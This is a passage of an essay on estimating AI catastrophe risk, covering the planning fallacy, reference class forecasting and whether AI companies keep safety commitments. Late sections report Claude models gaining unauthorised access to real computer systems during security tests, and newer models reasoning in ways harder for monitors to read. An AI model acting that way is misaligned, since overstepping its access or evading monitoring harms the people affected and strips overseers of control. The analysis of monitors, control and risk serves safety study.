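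Actualism implies that the professor ought to decline, but also ought to agree and then write the comments, since that is the best course overall, and nobody can do both. Actualism also conflicts with a standard rule in the logic of obligation, that someone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes Jackson and Pargetter's reply that the professor can still do everything required. They argued that the professor ought to decline only because no comments would follow. If the professor did agree and write them, the duty to decline would never have applied. In a line collected by Stafforini, in *quotes ought implies can*, they allowed that perhaps nobody has ever met all their obligations, but insisted that a moral theory must at least leave people able to.

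In a passage quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), they also distinguished evaluating options from selecting which options to compare. Someone who asks whether the professor should agree compares agreeing with declining. Someone who asks whether the professor should agree and then write compares whole courses of action, so the two questions can have different answers.

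Critics still object that actualism lets the professor escape a duty by being lazy, but following possibilism would leave the student with no job. Under securitism, a middle position associated with the philosopher Douglas Portmore, the answer depends on what the professor can make sure of now. If a firm resolution today would lead to finished comments, the professor ought to make it and agree, but if no resolution would last, the professor ought to decline. Researchers can sometimes secure more than they could by resolve alone, for instance by recruiting a colleague who would take over the project.

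Philosophers usually assume, for simplicity, that there is a definite fact about what the professor would do. A real researcher can only assign a probability to finishing. Suppose an AI company will let one outside team build a test for hidden aims. If a brilliant but unreliable researcher accepts the place, the risk of catastrophe will be 30% if the researcher finishes and 40% if the researcher gives up. If the researcher declines, a steadier team will build a cruder test, and the risk will be 35%. An actualist who reasons with probabilities would advise accepting only if the chance of finishing is above 50%. A possibilist would advise accepting and then finishing, however unlikely the researcher is to finish.

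Under possibilism, people may therefore assume a great deal about what they themselves will do, but nothing about what others will do. The researcher should take the best course open to her, and she cannot adopt the test on a company's behalf. Suppose a different project has a 50% chance of being finished if the researcher starts it, and companies would adopt a finished test 40% of the time. The risk is 10% if they adopt it and 40% otherwise, including if the project never starts.

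| What the researcher takes for granted | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Starting the project | 34% |
| Starting and finishing it | 28% |
| Starting, finishing and adoption by companies | 10% |

An actualist would use the 34% and a possibilist the 28%. Both would tell the researcher to start, since both figures are below 40%. Neither would use the 10%, which overstates the benefit of starting by a factor of five compared with the 34%.

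A campaigner can give speeches, meet officials and donate money, but cannot choose on behalf of humanity, and so has to judge each of these actions by how governments would respond. The word "we" makes it tempting to use the 10% estimate anyway, because humanity as a whole could carry out something like AI 2040's Plan A, and a possibilist might say that it ought to.

By contrast, a chief executive who is deciding today whether to run a finished test on a finished model can make that happen. So the chief executive can properly ask what the risk would be if the company ran the test, though the answer still depends on what other companies do. But whether the company keeps a promise to test a model that is three years away depends on decisions its leaders will make later, under pressure from rivals. A chief executive who makes that promise has the same problem as Professor Procrastinate, and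 may not be the person who has to keep it.

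## The planning fallacy and how far it applies to research plans

A chief executive who promises to test a model three years from now can give people the wrong idea of the risk in two ways. One is to quote the risk as if the company were certain to keep the promise. The other is to allow for the chance that the company breaks the promise but underestimate that chance.

In the example of the test for hidden aims, the overall estimate should be 34%. Someone who makes the first error will say 10%. Someone who makes the second will say 22%, because they think companies are 60% likely to adopt the test when the evidence supports only 20%. Asking whether the estimate assumes success exposes only the first error, since the 22% already allows for the chance that companies refuse. Correcting the second error requires evidence of how often people carry out plans like this one.

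Psychologists call the second error the planning fallacy: people expect their own project to go as planned even though they know that most similar projects did not. Kahneman and Tversky (1977) described both errors in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report that became a well-known journal paper in 1979. They called the first "conditionality". For instance, an expert who forecasts a company's revenue will usually assume normal conditions without saying so, and leave out the chance of a war or a depression.

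### Inside and outside views

Kahneman and Tversky distinguished two kinds of information a forecaster can use. Singular information is about the case at hand, such as the author, style and plot of a new novel. Distributional information is about how similar cases turned out, such as how many copies novels usually sell. People who plan a project rely mostly on singular information. They imagine the steps, and each step looks likely to go well.

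A builder can finish on time only if there are no late deliveries, no strikes and no unusual weather. Each of these problems is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be substantial, and people don't add up the chances properly by intuition. Allowing some extra time rarely helps enough, because planners start from their original figure and stay too close to it. Kahneman and Tversky recommended an "external" approach, which asks how long such projects usually take, over an "internal" one, which tries to work out what might go wrong with this project. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) notes that the internal approach later became known as the "inside view". The external approach is now called the "outside view".

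*How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (2013) retells Kahneman's story about a group planning a school curriculum. When asked about comparable teams, an expert in the group admitted with some discomfort that not all of them had finished. Of those that had, he could recall none that took less than seven years or more than ten. He already had this information but didn't share it until he was asked directly.

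Knowing a project well can make the problem worse, because the more details people know, the more unique the project looks. Kahneman and Tversky also thought wishful thinking was only part of the explanation, because people often underestimate time and cost even when they face a penalty for it. Power may add to the bias. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* cites an experiment by Guinote in which people made to feel powerful were more likely to underestimate how long a task would take.

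### What students predicted and what they did

The best-known experiments are in Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*. In the first of five studies, they telephoned 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honours thesis and asked each for three forecasts of when they would submit it.

| Forecast | Average days from the call | Students who finished by then |
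|---|---|---|
| If everything went as well as possible | 27.4 | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 29.7% |
| If everything went as badly as possible | 48.6 | 48.7% |
| Actual submission | 55.5 | |

More than half of the students missed even their worst-case date. The averages leave out four students who hadn't submitted two semesters later, so they understate the delay. The forecasts were still informative, because students who predicted a later date tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77.

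The second study comes closest to measuring an execution probability. Students named an academic project they intended to finish within a week, predicted when they would finish it, and said how sure they were. On average they were 74% sure, but they finished only 37% of the projects by the predicted time. For jobs such as fixing a bicycle or cleaning a flat, they were 70% sure and finished 42.5% on time. Telling some of them in advance that the researchers would check their accuracy made no difference.

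These students were much better at finishing their work than at predicting when they would finish. Of those with a deadline set by someone else, 81% met it. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone relying on a research team, but the students knew their deadlines. A team building a test for hidden aims has to finish before someone deploys a system that hides its aims well enough to be dangerous, and nobody knows when that will be.

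Buehler and colleagues then looked for the cause. When students thought aloud while making a forecast, 71% of their remarks were about how they would do the work. Only 3% were about what might go wrong, and 1% about earlier problems. In another study, students predicted when they would complete a one-hour computer tutorial. Some first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments, and they were still too optimistic. Others also described how the same thing could happen with this assignment. In that group, 60% finished by the time they had predicted, compared with 29% of those who had no prompting, and the average forecast was almost exactly right.

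Individual forecasts did not improve, though, missing by an average of 1.9 days with the exercise and 1.8 days without it. The exercise had made some students too pessimistic, and their errors offset those of students who were still too optimistic. A correction like this is useful to someone with a hundred projects, but it is little help in predicting which of them will be late.

Outsiders overestimated how long the work would take. In the last study, 123 other students each read about one person from the tutorial experiment and predicted when that person would finish. The observers predicted 8.5 days on average, while the participants had predicted 5.5 and actually took 6.8. The observers were far more likely than the participants to mention the person's record or think of obstacles, but their predictions were no more accurate. The record was misleading here because these students finished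 the tutorial earlier than they said they usually finished such work. An outside critic's lower estimate of an execution probability therefore isn't necessarily more accurate.

### How general the bias is

Later research suggests that people tend to underestimate how long their projects will take, but not always. *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future* (Friesdorf, 2020), by a doctoral student of Buehler's, reports six further studies on personal projects. In the first two, people knew they tended to finish slightly later than predicted, but knowing this did not make their next prediction less optimistic. In the other four, with 1,425 participants, before making a new prediction people compared their past predictions with what had happened. This reduced the optimism in three of the four studies.

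Reviews of the wider literature find a less consistent pattern. *From Origami to Software Development* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2012) reports that underestimates outnumber overestimates in engineering and management research, but not in psychology. Their later book chapter, *How We Predict Time Usage* (2018), puts the typical error at 20–30% and reports no general tendency to underestimate or overestimate. However, the median overrun was about 20% among software projects of at least 100 working hours.

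Even that difference between small and large jobs may be partly an illusion, as their earlier review pointed out. Jobs that turned out large will include some that are large only because they grew unexpectedly, so the group as a whole will look underestimated even if the forecasts were unbiased.

Part of the disagreement is about whether people were predicting working time or completion dates. According to the 2012 review, many studies fail to separate the two. The computer tutorial took about an hour, and students finished it about a week after getting the instructions, so they must have misjudged when they would do it, not how long it would take. A research team may likewise correctly estimate that a test needs 2,000 hours of work but misjudge when its members will be free to do it.

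### Costs and benefits of large projects

The largest body of evidence on how plans compare with results comes from Bent Flyvbjerg, who has collected data on construction and other big projects for more than two decades. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) compares the inflation-adjusted costs of 11,011 projects of 23 types with the estimates at the final decision to go ahead. Some of the results follow.

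| Project type | Average cost overrun | Projects more than 50% over budget |
|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 1% | 2% |
| Roads | 15% | 10% |
| Information technology | 73% | 18% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 75% | 37% |
| Nuclear power | 120% | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 157% | 76% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 233% | 52% |

Only 5,596 of the projects, or about 51%, went over budget. The averages are high because some of the overruns were very large. In information technology the average overrun was 73%, though fewer than one project in five went more than 50% over. The share of projects that met a given standard is therefore a better basis for an execution probability than the average overrun, which a few extreme cases can dominate.

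Flyvbjerg and colleagues think that projects go well when people build them by repeating one standard part, as with solar cells, and badly when each project is unique. If this also applies to research, research projects will often go badly, because researchers are rarely funded to repeat the same work.

Finishing a project doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) analyzes an earlier dataset of 2,062 public investments, in which railways cost 40% more than planned on average and attracted 34% fewer passengers. Rapid bus lines fell 58% short of their expected benefits. For roads, bridges and power plants, forecasts of benefits were fairly accurate, but forecasts of costs were not. Similarly, an AI safety plan could produce a test that no company runs, and planners can be too optimistic about whether companies will use the test even if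 they correctly estimate the work needed to build it.

### Reference class forecasting

Flyvbjerg turned the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting. A reference class is a set of similar past projects. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) gives three steps: identifying the class, working out the distribution of its results, and comparing the new project with that distribution. If 80% of comparable roads cost no more than 1.3 times their estimate, a government that wants to be 80% sure of staying within budget should set aside 1.3 times the estimate for its new road.

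Kahneman and Tversky's original version had two more steps, to make use of what an expert knows about the case. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes a similar five-step method for executives. Suppose a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its kind average 4,000. The publisher would correctly say which of two books will sell more 80% of the time. Doubling that and subtracting one gives a rough measure of predictive skill, 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The forecast should keep only that fraction of the distance from the average:

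4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800

A publisher whose hunches had no predictive value should forecast sales of 4,000 for every book. When Kahneman and Tversky proposed the procedure, they warned that nobody had tested it systematically. Flyvbjerg and Bester cite several later evaluations that found reference class forecasting accurate for large projects, and report that Britain and Denmark have made it mandatory for some public investments.

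The UK government's *Green Book supplementary guidance* tells officials to adjust for optimism using data from similar projects, and gives standard percentages to use when they have no better data. HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* adds 2% to 24% to the capital cost of a standard building. For "equipment/development", the category closest to research, it adds 10% to 200% to the capital cost and 10% to 54% to the time. The upper figures are averages from past projects at an early stage of planning, so they are not worst cases.

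### Is optimism the cause?

Flyvbjerg attributes the overruns mainly to "delusion", or honest optimism, and "deception", in which promoters understate costs to win approval. Flyvbjerg and Bester describe the head of a large infrastructure company who blamed an overrun on delays, difficult ground and rising prices. They answered that all three are common on such projects, so the real mistake was planning as though they would not happen.

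In 2018 two academics in Australia, Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, attacked this research as "akin to being fake news". They questioned its methods and said that attributing cost overruns to either error or lying ignored how complicated large construction projects are. *Academics clash over causes of transport project cost rises* (Forster, 2018) quotes them as writing that "no evidence at all" supported delusion and deception as the main explanations. Flyvbjerg, Ansar, Budzier and 11 co-authors replied in *Five things you should know about cost overrun* (2018), criticising the practice of mixing baselines, removing outliers and using unreliable data from consultancies.

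The size of an overrun depends on which estimate it is measured from. If a government approves a railway at an estimated £100 million, signs contracts for £130 million and ends up paying £140 million, the overrun is 40% from the approval estimate but only about 8% from the contracts. Flyvbjerg's group measures from the approval estimate because the government used it to make its decision. Researchers' estimates can change in the same way between the grant application and the final report.

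The way projects are selected can also make planners look overoptimistic, without any delusion or deception. Suppose every project in a group has a 50% chance of finishing on time. Half of the planners guess 70% and the other half guess 30%, so they are right on average. If funders back only the projects with a 70% forecast, half of those will still be late, and their planners will look 20 points too optimistic. Flyvbjerg and Bester acknowledge that their data may contain this kind of selection, and Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen give it as one reason people think overoptimism is more common than it is.

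Cost data alone can't show how much each cause contributes, but someone who only wants a better forecast may not need to know. A plan that has won funding or attention against competition probably needs a downward correction whether its authors were deluded, dishonest or just lucky in their guesses. The cause does matter for prevention, because penalties for bad forecasts might deter deception but would do little about selection.

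### Multiplying along a chain

The builder who needs no strikes, no late deliveries and no bad weather faces the same arithmetic as a researcher whose plan has many steps. Suppose the test for hidden aims requires a team to raise the money, hire the staff, finish the test, find that it works, persuade companies to adopt it, and do all this before it is too late. If each step has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance of completing all six is

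0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 26%

If the risk is 10% when the plan succeeds and 40% when it fails, the overall estimate is about 32%. A researcher who felt about 80% confident in each of the six steps and applied the same figure to the whole plan would get 16%.

If a plan has six steps, each with an 80% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the whole plan has a 26% chance of success. A researcher who overestimates each step's chance at 90% will put the plan's chance at 53%, about twice the correct figure.

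But the same arithmetic lets a critic make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps, a mistake sometimes called the multiple-stage fallacy. For example, a critic could split the hiring step, at 80%, into advertising the posts, finding good candidates and getting them to accept, and give each of those 80% too. Hiring would then have a 51% chance, although nothing about it had changed. The three parts would have to average about 93% to match the original 80%. People are reluctant to give such high figures, and the resulting error grows with the number of steps. Twenty steps at 99% each give an overall chance of 82%, but at 95% each they give only 36%.

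Dividing a job into parts also affects forecasts of how long it will take. In one experiment, people's predictions were already slightly too long, and dividing the job made them longer and less accurate. In another, people had been too optimistic, and dividing the job made their predictions more accurate. Whether it helps seems to depend on whether the original forecast was too long or too short.

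Joe Carlsmith faced this problem in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), an influential paper that divided the path to an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. The first is that it becomes feasible to build powerful AI systems that make and carry out plans. The last is that humanity permanently loses power to such systems in a way that counts as an existential catastrophe. Multiplying the probabilities gave about 5%. Carlsmith warned readers to be careful with numbers attached to a many-step argument, and added an appendix to guard against some of the problems. He also made each premise conditional on the ones before it. By May 2022 his estimate had risen above 10%.

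That revision shows how sensitive such totals are to small changes in their premises. With six equally likely premises, raising each from about 61% to about 68%, a change few people would notice in their own opinions, doubles the product from 5% to 10%.

Splitting a chain of steps too finely makes the risk look too low when the chain leads to catastrophe, as in Carlsmith's argument, and too high when it leads to a successful safety plan. An optimist and a pessimist could each make the other's story look very unlikely by breaking it into a dozen steps. One safeguard is to estimate the whole chain directly as well and, if the two answers differ, find out why. Another is to check whether every step is necessary. For example, if regulators would require the test in half of the cases where companies refused it, the adoption step would be 90% likely and the plan's chance of success would rise from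 26% to 29%.

### Steps that succeed or fail together

Carlsmith's conditional wording deals with correlation between the steps, the same problem that arises when a planner makes several convenient assumptions at once. Suppose someone gives each of the six steps an 80% chance without assuming anything about the earlier ones. The chance of completing all six could then be anywhere from 80%, if the steps always succeed or fail together, to zero, if at least one step fails in every possible future, though not always the same one.

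A more realistic case lies between these. Imagine that three teams in four are strong, with a 95% chance at each step, and the rest are weak, with a 35% chance. Averaged over all teams, each step is 80% likely. The chance that a team completes all six is then

0.75 × 0.95⁶ + 0.25 × 0.35⁶ = 55%

This is more than twice the 26% that comes from treating the steps as independent. Almost every weak team fails early, so a team that has completed two or three steps is probably strong. The probability of completing a step, given that all earlier steps succeeded, is 80% for the first, 88% for the second, 92% for the third and about 95% by the fifth. A forecaster who gives 80% for the fifth step has not taken into account that the first four succeeded.

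Success at one step can also make success at the next less likely. A team that spends its whole budget on making the test reliable may have nothing left for persuading companies to use it, and a test thorough enough to catch a deceptive system may be too slow for anyone to want. In such cases, the true figure can be below 26%.

### When the result may be impossible

Most of the evidence so far is about delay and cost. Flyvbjerg's projects were all completed, because an unbuilt project has no final cost to compare with the estimate. Most of the thesis students eventually submitted. But a research team can keep to its schedule and budget and still find that what it was looking for does not exist.

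A correction for optimism about time can't account for the chance that a research result is impossible. The Treasury's largest addition would extend a three-year development project to about four years and seven months, which still implies that it will finish. A research plan needs a separate probability that the result is possible. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a reliable test for hidden aims can be built with anything like today's methods. If it can, the team has a 50% chance of finding it within three years and an 80% chance within six. The chance of success is then 30% after three years and 48% after six, and more time can't raise it above 60%.

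Delay also means something different here. A railway that is three years late is still a railway, and nobody begins to doubt that trains can run on it. If the research team has found nothing after three years, the chance that the test is possible falls from 60% to 43%:

(0.6 × 0.5) ÷ (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4) = 0.43

The team has about a 26% chance of success in the next three years, barely half the chance it would have if it were starting afresh and the test were known to be possible. Someone who treats the plan as only behind schedule will miss this difference.

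Kahneman and Tversky thought that the planning fallacy applied to research. They called scientists "notoriously prone" to underestimate how long a project will take, even after many failures to keep to a schedule, though they gave no figures. But they classed predicting the date of an effective cure for leukaemia as an essentially unique problem, where a forecaster has little or no information about how similar cases turned out and has to rely on the case itself. Developing a method for making superhuman AI safe seems more like finding that cure than like completing a typical research project.

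### Which past projects count

People who accept the outside view can still disagree about which class of past projects a research plan belongs to. A test for hidden aims, for example, could be classed as software, an academic research project, an attempt to detect deception or a proposed industry standard. Kahneman and Tversky saw that the choice involves a trade-off. A broad class has plenty of cases, many of them too different to be informative, while a narrow one has better matches but so few that the next project may fall outside anything seen before.

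The choice of reference class can matter more than any correction for bias, and anyone who wants a particular answer can probably find a class that gives it. Suppose 60% of the projects in one class met their goals and 10% did in another. If the risk is 10% when the test succeeds and 40% otherwise, the overall estimate is 22% using the first class and 37% using the second.

Yudkowsky's post *Planning Fallacy* recommends the outside view for work that is "broadly similar" to past projects, which means asking how long those projects took and ignoring any special reasons why the new one will be quicker. Researchers who use AI systems to write and run their experiments do have a special reason to expect faster progress than earlier teams made. It may be a good reason, but planners have always had reasons of this kind. The best check is whether other teams with the same tools have been finishing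 early.

Past cases can sometimes be easier to compare if the forecast is of a different quantity. Kahneman and Tversky suggested forecasting the percentage by which a new product would go over budget, rather than its cost, because percentage overruns can be compared across very different products. For a research programme, one could ask how often fields that set out to find a method for some purpose had a working one ten years later.

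If such a record suggested a 20% chance, an expert's confidence in a particular programme should raise that estimate only to the extent that experts' past judgements of this kind have been accurate. The rule for book sales can serve as a rough guide. If an expert said 80%, and such judgements had a correlation of 0.3 with results in that field, the estimate would rise to 20 + 0.3 × (80 − 20), or 38%.

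The steps of a plan don't all have to belong to the same reference class. Past projects are a fairly good guide to how long the team will take to hire people and write the software. Whether the test can work is mostly a technical judgement, with a wide margin of error. The obvious evidence on how likely companies are to adopt it is their record of keeping earlier promises about safety.

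## Whether AI companies carry out the safety work that estimates assume

The best-known promise on that record dates from July 2023, when OpenAI was setting up a team to work on "superalignment", which means getting AI systems that are far more capable than people to follow human intentions. In its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" on the problem over four years. Compute is processing power, which for AI comes mostly from expensive chips that every team in a company wants.

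The plan of OpenAI's Superalignment team needed a lot of computing power. The team meant to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on a huge scale to work out how to align its successors. OpenAI said that it had no way to control a superintelligence and that the team might fail, but it was "optimistic that a focused, concerted effort can solve this problem". Like a risk estimate that assumes a plan is carried out, this optimism applies only if the effort takes place.

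### What the superalignment team received

OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, after about ten months, when both the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported for Fortune that the team never got anything close to the promised 20%, according to half a dozen people who knew its work. OpenAI reassessed the team's regular allocation of computing power every quarter, and senior staff routinely refused its requests for extra chips between these reviews. The team still published some research, on getting a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

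Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting compute began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and Altman returned within days. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. If the five are right, the promise depended partly on Sutskever's standing in the company, but if the other source is right, OpenAI never really began to keep it.

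OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20%, so it is hard to say how far it fell short. One source told Kahn that the team did not know whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year at first with most of the compute in the fourth year. If the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023 was 100 units a year, the team would get 80 units over four years on the first reading and about 20 on either of the others. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1–2%, according to the summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*. That share is consistent with the third reading, the most generous to OpenAI, but OpenAI closed the team more than two years before most of the compute would have arrived.

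The pledge also covered only compute "secured to date", so the amount stayed fixed while OpenAI went on buying chips. If OpenAI's compute doubled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would be 10% of the total a year later and 2.5% after three years.

However, OpenAI promised the compute in its announcement to the problem of aligning superintelligence, not to the team alone, and expected many teams to contribute, so work elsewhere in the company might count. OpenAI did not respond when Fortune asked for comment, but Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, replied publicly to Leike, who had written that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". They thanked him and agreed that safety work had to keep pace with each new model. They also described a shift towards testing models under development and away from theoretical work on future ones.

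A forecaster who believed the original promise could have made a large mistake. In the example of the test for hidden aims, a forecaster who raised the probability of execution from 20% to 80% because a company had promised the resources would lower the overall estimate from 34% to 16%. When the company withdrew the resources, the estimate would rise again, even though no experiment had failed.

### A goal that Anthropic reached early

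Anthropic has published some goals that are easier to check. One, in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, concerns the filters that stop people from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic pays outsiders to find ways past its safeguards. In February 2026 it said that by 1 January 2027 it would develop an internal method at least as good at this as all of those outsiders combined. It had "moderate confidence" that it could, and warned that progress on a research problem is hard to predict. It finished on 6 October, after comparing an automated system's results against its biological weapons filters with the outsiders' results.

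"Moderate confidence" is an execution probability expressed in words. Unlike OpenAI's promise, the goal also had a deadline less than a year away and a test of success. But Anthropic judged its own success, and it could meet the goal without any action by a rival or a government. Its early finish is therefore weak evidence about whether companies would keep promises that made them lose their lead. Anthropic's archive also contains goals that it has "meaningfully modified", which any success rate would have to include.

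Two promises this different are far too few for reference class forecasting.

### Promises to stop

Several AI companies have policies on what to do if their models become dangerous. Anthropic pioneered these with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and calls its own a responsible scaling policy. The original idea was that a company would test its models as they improved and stop developing them if it found dangerous abilities it could not yet make safe.

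Anthropic has since given up the commitment to stop. In March 2026, Michael Dickens, a critic of the AI companies, wrote in *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose* that the third version of Anthropic's policy "removed all prior commitments to conditionally pause development". He thought that companies across the industry accept requirements for a future generation of models, then delete them when that generation arrives and the requirements are hard to meet.

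In an October exchange that appears in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin made the narrower objection that Anthropic had dropped its *unilateral* commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about the risk. He also criticised a second, weaker document, the "frontier compliance framework", which has no binding rules for models that Anthropic uses only internally.

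Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to Calvin. He defended both changes as necessary for flexibility, but conceded that Anthropic had handled some other matters on Calvin's list badly. He argued more broadly that Anthropic runs a "race to the top", raising standards across the industry by showing that responsible development is possible, and said this works much better for a company at the frontier. He also listed choices that had cost Anthropic money, such as supporting state AI laws when regulation was unpopular, filtering strictly for biological weapons, and delaying Mythos, a model that is very good at finding software vulnerabilities.

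The list shows that Anthropic sometimes holds back when no rule requires it to, so it might still pause without having promised to. But the flexibility Amodei wanted makes the policy less useful for predicting what Anthropic will do. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is 5% if the company pauses at the critical moment and 25% if it does not. If the forecaster thought a pause was 70% likely under the old policy and 20% likely under the new one, their overall estimate would rise from 11% to 21%.

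The 70% may have been too high to begin with. A promise to stop under certain conditions doesn't constrain a company until those conditions arise. The company can keep the promise for years while developing models as fast as it likes, so a forecaster can learn very little from that record about what it will do when stopping would let a rival take the lead.

### The 2024 plan, two years later

Such promises were the first step of a larger plan that Lawrence Chan, who had helped propose the promises, reviewed in *Have we already lost?* (April 2026). Chan wrote that, as of mid-2024, many people in AI safety hoped to gain time, mainly through the companies' conditional commitments. They would then make AI systems safe enough to use for research, though perhaps only up to the level where the systems doubled or tripled researchers' productivity. In the time gained, they would use those systems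 to work out how to make superintelligence go well. Chan thought people had put the least effort into this final step, and that many hoped to "wing it".

Chan found that the safety community had largely done its part. It invested heavily in Anthropic, trained people to test models for dangerous abilities, and developed ways to control existing systems. One commenter thought this was the plan of one group, based around the shared research centre Constellation, and that others had deliberately worked on alternatives.

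Much of what went wrong was outside the community's control. In the second part of *Have we already lost?*, Chan judged that voluntary commitments by individual companies were unlikely to hold. Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's policies were the next best after Anthropic's but much less strict. Many companies' policies didn't mention withdrawing a model from use, and xAI had plausibly already violated its own. The US administration had opposed or revoked many of the measures Chan had counted as progress and antagonised allies whose cooperation the plan might need. AI was also advancing fast enough that companies might automate nearly all programming by 2028, which left less time for everything else.

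Chan thought the community's own most ambitious technical research had disappointed too. He listed several programmes that aimed to solve large parts of the alignment problem rigorously, including "non-agentic AI scientists", the kind of system Bengio is working on, and said none had "really paid off in a massive way". He also thought the community had become so dependent on Anthropic that it had no real existence outside the company. Commenters called that claim an exaggeration, and one of them found it plausible for technical research but false for policy and forecasting.

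In 2024, a 90% estimate that the community would do its part would have been about right, but it would have been a mistake to use that figure as the probability that the whole plan would be carried out. Shlegeris's plan for companies has the same weakness, because safety researchers can develop its techniques but can't make anyone use them.

Chan still answered no to his title question, *Have we already lost?* In the third part, he pointed out that hardly anyone in AI development or policy wants to die, that the American public remains wary of AI, and that most government testing institutes and company safety teams have survived or grown. Two of his reasons were new since 2024. The first was that Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI despite having less compute, which made plans that need a careful company in the lead more plausible. The second was that improvised safety methods still worked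 on models more capable than some people had expected them to work on. Models were still poor at acting covertly, and the reasoning that some wrote out before answering was fairly honest, so people could monitor those models by reading it.

A commenter doubted that the good behaviour was encouraging, because Kokotajlo's forecast also had AI systems scheming only later. Events since April have also weakened the case that it was encouraging. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems three times during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models, "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The models do not seem to have been pursuing long-term goals of their own, the danger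 Chan was most relieved not to have seen.

### Interpretability research with narrower aims

Models' written reasoning has also become a less reliable guide. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In December, Lindsey (2026) cited both results in *Interpretability team priorities update* to explain a change in the work of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models.

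The team used to aim to fully understand the mechanisms in a neural network. It now prioritizes research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring a model's internal activity directly and finding out why a model misbehaved. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already turned away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" for similar reasons, as Smith and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

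Neither team broke a promise. Researchers should change their aims when they learn that the original ones can't be achieved or that something else is more urgent. But some risk estimates assume that by the time AI systems are dangerous, people will be able to examine a system's internals and identify its goals. Anyone relying on such an estimate should now consider that assumption less likely to hold, at least for the next year or two.

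In the narrower work, Lindsey's team has made progress on translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic runs monitors based on such tools, though Lindsey said they were not reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Because these monitors are already in use and full understanding is only a future possibility, the two safeguards belong in different risk estimates.

### Safeguards that exist and safeguards that are planned

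Risk managers have standard names for risk with and without planned safeguards. Inherent risk is the risk before any safeguards. Residual risk is what remains with the current safeguards, and target risk is what should remain once the planned ones are added.

Suppose an AI company estimates that a new model, if unmonitored, would have a 12% chance of doing serious damage within a year. The company's existing monitor lowers the chance to 6%, and a better one it plans to build would lower it to 2%. The 2% is a plan-conditional estimate. If the better monitor has only a 50% chance of being ready in time, the overall estimate is 4%, and a board member who heard "2%" would believe the risk was half that.

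The residual risk of 6% is close to a no-further-effort estimate. The inherent risk of 12% doesn't match any of the four estimates this report began with, because those all assume existing safeguards stay in place. It is still useful as an estimate of the risk if those safeguards failed.

Safeguards sometimes fail without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog, says the company revised one of its past ratings for chemical and biological risks after discovering an eleven-month gap in a filter's coverage. The post calls the revision a "quiet retroactive downgrade". If a filter blocks 90% of dangerous requests when it is on but is off half the time, it blocks only 45% on average. An estimate of residual risk that assumes 90% would be much too low.

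### Why Anthropic's risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which revealed the gap, covers the models the company had on 15 July 2026. The most capable was an unreleased model that Anthropic's staff used heavily. The company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in February. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised the rating because of the recent security incidents.

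*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post, explains how Anthropic reasons about the risk from misaligned models. For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic separately considers how likely the models are to have it, how much harm it would do if nothing stopped it, and how likely the safeguards are to fail. Multiplying the three gives the risk.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that models have it | Harm if nothing stops it | Chance that safeguards fail |
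|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | High (observed) | Low | Low |
| Unknown and severe, in most situations | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and severe, only in certain situations | Rated jointly with harm: low | Rated jointly with chance: low | Low |

The argument that safeguards will work depends on several steps. For most harms that Anthropic could reverse, it expects that a misaligned model would make many attempts, that many of them would happen where Anthropic is watching, that the monitors would detect at least one, and that staff would then deal with the problem. If each of these four steps has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have happened, there is a 66% chance that all four happen. Anthropic claims only that such harm is "likely" to be mitigated.

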